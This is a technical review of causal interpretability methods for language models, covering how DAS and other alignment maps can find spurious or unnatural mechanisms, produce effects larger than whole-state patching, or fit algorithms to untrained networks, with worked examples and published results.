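Distance from natural states at the patched site was often worse than chance at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can activate a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often requires a larger one. If so, choosing the interventions closest to natural states could favor the wrong-mechanism successes.

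The other two detectors rerun the model after the patch while keeping its later activity close to that of natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much support for the answer disappears. Their scores in the first column are high partly because restricting a new, normally silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly how the researchers identified the wrong-mechanism successes. The second column is a fairer test, and its results varied greatly. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, none of the detectors was reliably better than chance.

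The experiments also show that DAS can select hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the support for the new answer in 81% to 100% of successful swaps. On verb agreement, that happened in 0.2% to 7% of successful swaps in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Measuring IIA alone would not have revealed the problem, because in GPT-2 DAS changed the pronoun as intended about 90% of the time, almost always through a planted pathway.

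In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity after the patch largely stopped DAS from relying on planted pathways. On the pronoun task, it reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty did not help when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the variable. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways.

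### How often this happens without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then looked for the same signs in the original models. After ordinary patching or DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on later neurons being outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, they also excluded the most important direction at the site, which forced DAS to look elsewhere. None of the 2,232 successful interventions in that test depended heavily on later neurons being outside their natural range.

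Qwen was an exception. With the most important direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns showed the warning sign. These neurons were active in ordinary runs, but the interventions pushed them beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that are visible in single neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same measurement detected at least 80% of wrong-mechanism successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. It also missed pathways through attention heads or at other token positions.

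These results are consistent with the earlier finding in GPT-2's MLP. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems and therefore recommend using DAS. The rate could be much higher for directions inside MLPs.

### Using unnatural states as evidence

An experiment can be useful even if it puts a model in a state the model never enters on its own. For example, we could only tell the AND network from the OR network by making the two copies of the bit differ. GPT-2's backup heads also do little copying in ordinary runs, but we need to know about that copying to predict how the model responds to damage.

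An unnatural state limits what we can conclude from a successful swap. The swap shows what the network does when we force that state on it. To conclude that the network would reach the same answer in the same way on a different input, we also need evidence that the later computation resembles an ordinary run in which the variable has its new value. In the small network, the second unit is 0 in an ordinary run on the input 5. It is also 0 when we patch the third unit, but swapping along the mixed direction sets it to 2.

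This comparison depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts, so anyone making the claim should specify which parts it concerns. In a language model, the parts could be the outputs of whole heads and MLPs, which researchers can compare between patched and ordinary runs without choosing axes inside each component.

Someone who only wants to control the output may not need this evidence, and could use either direction in the small network. They would still need to test the intervention in many contexts, because a pathway that gives the right answer in one context can give a different answer in another, as unit 3 does in the network with answers A, B and C.

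## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state

Swapping along a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the whole source state, even though the swap copies only part of that state. For example, the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found for the IOI task had a larger effect than copying the entire state at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in most of the tasks and sites they measured. Researchers usually take a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that a direction carries the variable, so it matters whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the way DAS chooses directions.

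Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with whole-state patching at the same site, which involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed there. They measure the change in the log odds of the source input's answer over the base input's answer. They express it in units of the total effect, T, which is the change from replacing the whole input.

### Effects that add up

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which measures how much the output rises as the state moves in each direction. To first order, meaning that we treat the output as a linear function of the state, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ)d to the state, so it changes the output by

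(w·d)(d·Δ).

Suppose w = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1):

| Swapped | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First axis | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second axis | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The effects of the two axes add up to the effect of the whole state, and so do the effects of the last two directions. This holds for any complete set of perpendicular directions, because the changes they make to the state add up to Δ. A direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

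The largest possible effect of one direction is

(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2 = (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08.

Every swap puts the state somewhere on the circle (a sphere in higher dimensions) whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state. The output rises fastest in the direction of w, so the source state gives the largest output on the circle only if w and Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ, swapping along the best direction changes the output ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times as much as swapping the whole state. This ratio is 2.08 at the example's angle of 72° and 3.4 at 80°. At 90°, swapping along the best direction still changes the output, even though swapping the whole state has no effect.

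A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without isolating the variable better. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the input changes only the first coordinate. Swapping along the first axis has an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 1.21, because it also changes the second coordinate, which the input does not. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole state has no effect and the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as with the inactive pathway that Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about.

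### What the objective rewards

Geiger and colleagues defined DAS to work with any differentiable loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the patched network's probability for the source input's answer. This loss reaches zero only when p = 1, so a larger effect keeps lowering it even after the patched network is as confident as it would be on the source input itself. In the example above, training with cross-entropy moves the direction towards the one with an effect of 2.08.

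The squared error (effect − T)², where T is the total effect, penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. With T = 1 in the example, exactly two directions minimise it. The input changes the state along one, the direction of Δ, and the state affects the output along the other, the direction of w. All the directions between them have an effect above 1. Minimising this error therefore prevents overshooting, but it does not determine a unique direction.

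### The last state before the output

This account is simplest to test at the last layer's output at the final position. That output is a complete cut, so whole-state patching there has an effect of exactly T, and any larger effect is one the network does not produce on the source input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions at this site in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. When they trained with cross-entropy, the effect of DAS significantly exceeded T in 1,103 of these combinations, and its median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they trained with squared error from the same initial directions, the median distance from T was only 3.0%. Only the objective had changed, so it must account for most of the excess.

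The angle between w and Δ also predicted how large the excess could become. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, so Δ, the difference between the two states, was mostly perpendicular to w, the direction that affects the output. The angle computed from the training pairs predicted the largest effect of any direction with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model, except in Gemma-2, which caps its output scores. Within model families, the largest possible effect grew by 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three models.

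In 28 cases, some direction significantly exceeded T but cross-entropy DAS did not. In 27 of these, the base answer was "ever", to which the models typically gave a probability below 1%. Making "ever" less likely greatly increases the log odds but barely lowers the cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the source answer, and that probability hardly changes. DAS therefore missed most of the gain in log odds, as we would expect if the objective determines which direction DAS finds.

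The one-direction limit matters for tasks with many answers. If one pair needs a change along the first axis and another needs an equal change along the second, no single direction can achieve more than half of the total effect on average. On IOI with twenty names, cross-entropy DAS typically reached 0.15 to 0.23 times T with one direction and 1.13 to 1.60 times T with 16.

### Partial cuts

Most other sites in the network are partial cuts. The output also depends on positions that keep their base values after the patch, so the effect of patching the whole state may not equal T and has to be measured.

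This makes the reference less certain. In the two-copy AND network, patching the first unit alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, so a researcher relying on that result would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the unit. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure each site in its "best context", which can include one other region of the sentence in the same layer. In the AND network, patching the second unit alone has no effect and patching both changes the output by 1, so the first unit contributes 1 when the second is also patched. If three copies fed the gate, the best context would still miss each copy's contribution, because it can include only one other region.

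Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites, each one region of a sentence at one layer, in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites, and at 15,998 when they measured whole-state patching in its best context. Depending on the model and the way of summing, 51% to 64% of DAS's total effect was beyond what whole-state patching produced.

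At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in its best context. Most of these DAS effects were small (the median was 0.04 times T), though about one in ten was above 0.43 times T. A map of DAS effects would show all these sites as places where intervening on the variable changes the answer, although there is no evidence that the network itself uses them this way.

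Inside the network, T is also too high a target for the squared error, because most sites carry only part of the total effect. Directions trained with this target had a median effect 0.09 T above that of whole-state patching, almost as much as the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target, the learned direction's effect was close to it. This match is weak evidence that the direction is the right one, because the training required it.

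A direction chosen without training can also change the output more than patching the whole state does. Patching along the difference between the two classes' average states had 88% of the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 93%. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 211%. The excess therefore requires only a direction that combines what the input changes with what later layers respond to.

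### Changes in attention

The first-order account works less well inside the network. At 4,894 sites, the effect of DAS exceeded the maximum that the account predicts, mostly because DAS changed where later attention heads attended.

An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If a is the gradient of a site's score, swapping along d changes the score by (a·d)(d·Δ), which has the same form as the effect on the output. When a and Δ are perpendicular, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order, but swapping along a direction between a and Δ raises it. A site that receives 1% of a head's attention needs its score to rise by about log(100) ≈ 4.6 to receive half, and swapping along a learned direction can sometimes raise it that much when copying the whole state cannot.

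To measure the role of attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, it removed 75% of the effect of DAS. The median share of the effect removed ranged across models from 57% to 72% on tasks about negation and long-distance dependencies, compared with 16% to 26% on agreement tasks.

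### Variables that oppose each other

It can also be correct for part of the state to change the output more than the whole state does. In the network that computes "p and q", swapping only p correctly changed the answer in a case where copying the whole state did not, because the change in q counteracted the change in p. The second axis counteracts the first in the same way in the example with w = (2, −1). If those axes stood for separate variables, 2 would be the correct effect of changing the first, and whole-state patching would be a poor reference.

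Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly avoid this problem by using tasks whose intended answer is the source input's own answer. However, the two inputs could differ in a second feature that works against the first. In six agreement tasks, for example, the subject's noun changed along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, each model's median DAS effect at the last state was between 1.20 and 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. So the noun did not cause the excess in these tasks, but another feature that always accompanies the plural could have.

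### Published benchmark scores

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammar tasks, such as whether "The guards behind the managers" continues with "are" or "is". Each method was scored by its effect on the log odds at its best region in each layer, averaged over layers. In Pythia-6.9b, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe scored 3.42, and the difference between class averages scored 2.91.

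Arora and colleagues suspected that much of this lead came from DAS's access to the model's outputs during training. As a control, they replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and subtracted each method's effect on this task from its effect on the original one. DAS then scored 2.48 in the same model, below the probe's 3.79.

Their appendix also gives scores for whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as the reference. DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, depending on model size, and scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The other six methods rarely scored higher than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 tasks. Correcting this in five of the smaller models raised the score for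 the difference between class averages from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. The simpler method therefore recovered nearly all of the network's own effect, but DAS still ranked first by effect size.

In the regions where DAS had its largest effects, whole-state patching in its best context did about as well as it did in its own best regions, so DAS's lead did not come from finding better regions either.

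The re-analysis supports some of the original conclusions. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a suitable continuation. Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1b moves this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb, and whole-state patching shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS still had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times T at "No", where the effect of whole-state patching was at most 0.06 times T. Someone using only the DAS map would think the network still relied on the first word in those layers.

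Another published result is less certain. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges et al., 2024) reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b. The code patched the direction at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut, so copying the whole state would score exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval was not entirely above 100% in any of the seven models they tested, so this experiment does not establish that the direction changes the output more than the whole state does.

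RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of entities such as cities, and MIB, a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, mostly score accuracy rather than effect size. Accuracy can show that a learned direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching only when whole-state patching gets some answers wrong. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that even linear maps sometimes have an IIA above the network's own accuracy. At the last state, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured median accuracies per model of 96–100% for DAS with cross-entropy, 93–97% for whole-state patching and 86–94% for DAS with squared error.

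RAVEL also includes pairs in which one attribute has to change while others stay the same. Whole-state patching copies all the attributes, so it should fail on these pairs, and MIB reports that it does. Whole-state patching is therefore not a useful reference for methods meant to separate variables.

### Matching distributions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose CDAS, which keeps the swaps of DAS but trains them to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. They argue that maximising the probability of one answer encourages overfitting. Because CDAS penalises overshooting the source run's probabilities, it should produce less excess than training with cross-entropy.

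Tanyel and Ayvaz found that at the last state, the median effect of CDAS was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T in every model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T. Inside the network, CDAS had the same problem as the squared error aimed at T, because its objective is to reproduce the entire source output from a site that may carry only a little of the information. CDAS had a significant effect at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, compared with 4,300 such sites for cross-entropy.

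*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) also matches distributions, but uses the learned intervention only to suggest hypotheses. It studies how a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma changes if the prompt suggests that the author is in the wrong. The researchers train a small network to edit the residual stream so that the model's next-token probabilities for a fixed response match those it would have with or without the suggestion. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, this removed 47.8% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Training the same network to reproduce activations removed only 20.4%.

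This editing network has more freedom than DAS because it can add vectors that are not part of any source state. Im and colleagues therefore looked for the tokens where its edits mattered most, then patched the original model's activations at those tokens. They found that much of the suggestion's influence passes through the question statement and filler tokens such as spaces and punctuation. This evidence comes from ordinary patching, so it does not depend on the editing network having learned the model's mechanism.

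Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to natural ones. This addresses a different problem, and it may not stop a swap along a learned direction from changing the output more than copying the whole source state does. Such a swap never moves the state further than copying the whole source state would, so its larger effect on the output does not require an unusually large change to the state.

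### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site in its best context, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut, its effect is exactly T.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
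3. If the reference is not significantly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The following results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B on reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", in multiples of T:

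| Site | Whole state, best context | DAS | DAS, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at either layer when measured by DAS alone, but whole-state patching reverses that order. Holding attention fixed removes nearly all of the DAS effect at "cherished". It makes no difference at the last state, because no attention follows.

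A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, because patching one site alone can miss what it contributes together with another site. A ratio of 1 also does not show that the direction represents the variable. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues designed, swapping along the mixed direction changes the output from 1 to 5, exactly as copying the whole state does. The check would find no excess for the mixed direction, although swapping along the best direction would change the output to about 9.3.

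## Alignment maps that fit an algorithm to an untrained network

DAS can only rotate a layer's activations before it swaps part of them. A network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, so some researchers use more flexible alignment maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost any network with any algorithm. They also fitted such maps to untrained language models.

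### Three families of alignment map

An alignment map of this kind is an invertible function φ that turns an activation vector h into a vector z with the same number of coordinates. We assign some of these coordinates to a variable. To intervene, we compute z for the base and the source, copy the assigned coordinates from the source into the base, and apply φ⁻¹ to get an activation vector to pass to the later layers.

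Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare three families of map, each of which relies on a hypothesis about how networks store information:

| Family | φ(h) | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | h itself | Privileged basis: separate groups of neurons carry separate variables |
| Rotations | Wh, where W is an orthogonal matrix | Linear representation: variables occupy directions or flat subspaces |
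| Non-linear maps | the output of a reversible neural network | Non-linear representation: variables may occupy curved regions |

Grant and colleagues allow W to be any invertible matrix, which gives a family between the second and the third.

A reversible network splits its input vector into two halves, u and v, and each of its layers computes

u′ = u + F(v)  
v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, we can undo the layer by computing v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

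Such maps are useful for some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position in a sequence. Suppose the base state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the source state is (0, 10), with length 10. To give the base state the source's position but keep its symbol, we double it to (6, 8). No swap along a fixed direction does this for every pair of states, but in polar coordinates we can swap the length and leave the angle unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model.

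### The theorem

The theorem states that some alignment map gives a perfect match on every interchange intervention, for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could with all texts or all digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it, without a tie.
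4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding. In a small trained network, they found no two identical hidden states among 1,280,000 inputs. The third condition can fail because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

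The proof constructs φ much like a lookup table. Take a network that computes "p and q" from two bits and has a different hidden state for each of the four inputs. We give these states new coordinates:

| p, q | z₁ | z₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each coordinate identifies the input on its own, so z₁ can stand for p, with 1 and 2 meaning "p is 0" and 3 and 4 meaning "p is 1". If the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, replacing the base's z₁ with the source's gives the coordinates (3, 2). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they refer to. The algorithm outputs 1, because p is now 1 and q is still 1. We therefore define φ⁻¹(3, 2) as an unused hidden state for which the network outputs 1. Doing the same for the other 11 mixed pairs of coordinates makes IIA equal to 1.

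The same network also fits an algorithm that first checks whether p equals q, then outputs 1 if they are equal and q is 1. Here z₁ stands for "p equals q", and its values 1 and 4 mean yes. The same swap produces (3, 2), but p and q differ in the source, so the algorithm predicts 0. We define φ⁻¹(3, 2) as a state for which the network outputs 0, and IIA is again 1. The two alignments give opposite outputs for the same base, source and coordinate, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer either.

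The general proof works through the network layer by layer in this way. The second condition lets every state have its own label, and the third guarantees that states with the required outputs exist. There are always enough unused states because a small change to a state doesn't change the network's answer, so a whole region of states leads to each output.

The proof can also start from any assignment of variables to layers that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every coordinate it creates identifies the whole input. If an algorithm has only one intermediate variable, we can therefore place that variable in any hidden layer and at any coordinate.

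### Equality in the third layer

Sutter, Minder and colleagues returned to the hierarchical equality task to test whether gradient descent can find such maps. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They tried three algorithms. The first computes *left* and *right*, which record whether each pair of objects matches, and then checks whether the two values are equal. The second computes only *left* as a separate step. The third copies the first object and does everything else in a single final step. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

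IIA for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer when the alignment map was a rotation, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations would naturally conclude that the network computes the equalities early and has finished using them by layer 3.

Rotations have to fail in the third layer if the output score is a linear function of that layer's activations, which is how the paper defines the network. After a swap, the score is then the sum of a part that depends on the source and a part that depends on the base. Let a_T and a_F be the source's part when its *left* is True or False, and b_T and b_F the base's part when its *right* is True or False. If a positive score means True, the algorithm requires

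a_T + b_T > 0 and a_F + b_F > 0,  
a_T + b_F < 0 and a_F + b_T < 0.

The two sums in each line add up to the same total, a_T + a_F + b_T + b_F, which cannot be both positive and negative. At least one of the four swaps must therefore give the wrong answer, and IIA cannot exceed 75% if the four cases are equally common.

A non-linear map can succeed because φ⁻¹ itself makes the comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows how this is possible. It computes *left*, separately computes *answer* from all four objects, and outputs *answer*. In this circuit, *left* has no effect on the output, and no variable stands for *right*. But we can describe the circuit's state with *left* and a new variable,

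right = (left equals answer).

On the input A, A, B, C, *left* is True and *answer* is False, so *right* is False. To change *left* to False and keep *right* False, we also have to change *answer* to True, which makes the output True, as the two-step algorithm predicts. Changing *left* alone in the original circuit would not change the output, so the comparison happens in the change of coordinates.

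The success of the non-linear map therefore shows that the third layer contains enough information to recover the equalities, but not that the network still has to compare them after that layer. The distances between hidden states fit this interpretation. From the first layer to the third, the average distance between the closest states with different answers grew from 0.024 to 0.089, while the distance between the closest states with different equalities grew only from 0.011 to 0.015. The equalities nevertheless remained distinguishable in the third layer.

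### Language models before training

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to align the equality algorithms with networks at their random initial weights. In the first layer, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. Alignment was easier in the later layers. These networks had not learned to compute the variable in any layer, though the same pattern in a trained network might look like evidence about where the network computes it.

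They then aligned Pythia language models with an algorithm for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. They intervened on half the coordinates in the middle layer.

After full training, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could perform the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million could not. Yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA in the untrained versions of all four. The two smaller models were harder to align after full training than before any training, possibly because their states had become more alike late in training, which makes it harder for a map to distinguish inputs.

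The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it does not cover these results. A network that fails the task cannot match the algorithm perfectly on every pair, because it gives its usual wrong answers when the base and the source are the same input. When the two inputs differ, the map can send the mixed coordinates to a state that produces the right answer. IIA can therefore be close to 100% on pairs of different inputs even if the network's own accuracy is no better than chance.

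The map can learn the task from its training labels. Muratore and Mathis point out that these labels usually come from an algorithm written before anyone studied the model. In the IOI experiment, each map was trained on a million interventions labelled with the answers the algorithm would give. The untrained model only needed distinguishable states and a way to reach each answer. Muratore and Mathis propose a method that needs no correct answers. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct ones. Training without correct answers removes one way for a map to pick up information that the model lacks.

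### New names and simpler maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. For the algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with all three families, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a reversible network on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples. With the full training set, it never got above 55%, even on the training examples. The network could memorise a small set of examples but was not flexible enough for the general case.

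Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude from the experiments that such maps are strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map was fairly easy to learn for the two equality algorithms.

A map may also fail on new inputs. The main IOI experiment tested maps on new sentences that reused names from the training sentences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the test set. They could no longer align the untrained model, while the trained model's IIA was still perfect with a non-linear map and fairly high with a rotation. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, so testing on new names is much better than testing on new sentences alone.

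However, the new-name experiment intervened on only one layer. It shows that a strict test can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but not whether such a test can distinguish one layer from another. In the equality task, the non-linear map still worked in every layer when the test objects were new random numbers, so new inputs of the same kind were not enough to restore the contrast between layers.

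Simpler maps succeeded only later in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the IOI task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

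This suggests reporting the simplest map that works at each layer, instead of a single location. In the equality network, rotations work better in the first layer than in the third, so the contrast between layers would reappear. But the result would depend on how we measure simplicity. A map can be more complex because it has more layers, wider layers or more swapped coordinates, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find it intuitive to prefer a family of maps that tracks the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

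### The case for linear maps

Restricting φ to rotations rules out the maps that the theorem relies on, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Low IIA with a rotation could therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the variable or that it stores the variable nonlinearly, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish the two.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared the families on networks with a known algorithm. The task used three facts, A, B and C, each of which was whether two objects were equal. The correct output is the same for both of these algorithms:

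(A and B) or (B and C)  
B and (A or C)

The first algorithm computes the two brackets before combining them. The second computes B and "A or C". One network was trained to store the first algorithm's intermediate variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's. With rotations, the algorithm each network was trained on had a perfect IIA, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared, and both algorithms had a perfect IIA in the second network.

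This is good evidence that non-linear maps can hide a real difference. It is weaker evidence for using rotations on other networks, because training had put the variables in separate neurons, so a rotation was certain to find them. A network that stored its variables in curved regions would be a fairer test of the linear assumption.

Researchers had a similar dispute about probes. If a layer loses no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover every property of the input. A weak probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. Researchers proposed controls for how much a probe can memorise, explicit trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, and scores based on minimum description length. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, none of these remedies settled the dispute. Arora and colleagues had already adapted one of the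 remedies to interventions in their control task with arbitrary words.

An alignment map both reads and writes activations, so a map that is too powerful can perform part of the algorithm itself, as φ⁻¹ does in the third layer of the equality network. This undermines the reason for preferring interventions to probes, which is that interventions are supposed to test whether the network uses the variable.

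### Spurious matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also produce matches that do not reflect the network's computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that no competent English model should follow: the gender of a singular subject determines the number of the verb. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

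Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first encodes gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and does not affect the verb. The second controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". Both subjects are singular, so the man's state is (−1, −1) and the woman's is (1, −1). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, a swap along one direction of a rotation can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which is not enough to produce "are".

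An arbitrary invertible matrix allows more freedom because the intervention can measure the difference between two states along one vector and write the change along another, as long as the vectors' dot product is 1. If it measures along (1, 0.5) and writes along (0, 2), the difference (2, 0) gives a measurement of 2 and a change of (0, 4). The man's state becomes (−1, 3), and the model answers "are".

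Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible matrix can create one whenever the inputs and outputs are separated cleanly enough along the two directions. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too. In Pythia-1b, they produced strong effects for the gender rule with a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates.

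Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of a language model, but the second example is more plausible. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so we carry 1 to the tens. If we replace this carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should change to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers could not locate the carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map produced a match.

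This match resembled the gender rule. In the plane the map used, inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other changed the answer by 10. For ordinary agreement between a subject and a verb, the two directions could coincide. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model could have compensated. Most tellingly, the same carry direction could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry always adds 10.

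These checks can reject a candidate with high IIA, but they do not find the real carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also point out that an alignment could be unique and still be parasitic. So even if a restriction on φ left exactly one possible site, we would need separate evidence that the network uses it.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping between a system's physical states and the program's states, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the program. The theorem revives the problem because its alignment maps do match the algorithm's causal relations under intervention.

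The formal definition gives no reason to reject unusual coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact abstraction remains exact after an invertible change of the network's variables, provided we change the interventions to match. Judgements about particular cases can also depend on the definition of causality. Wu and colleagues made this point about inactive pathways, and Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald make it in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025).

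Geiger, Harding and Icard would say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, as long as we specify the class of maps. Such a map still lets us control the network, because it identifies an intervention with the predicted effect for every change to the algorithm's variables. But they say that not every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training.

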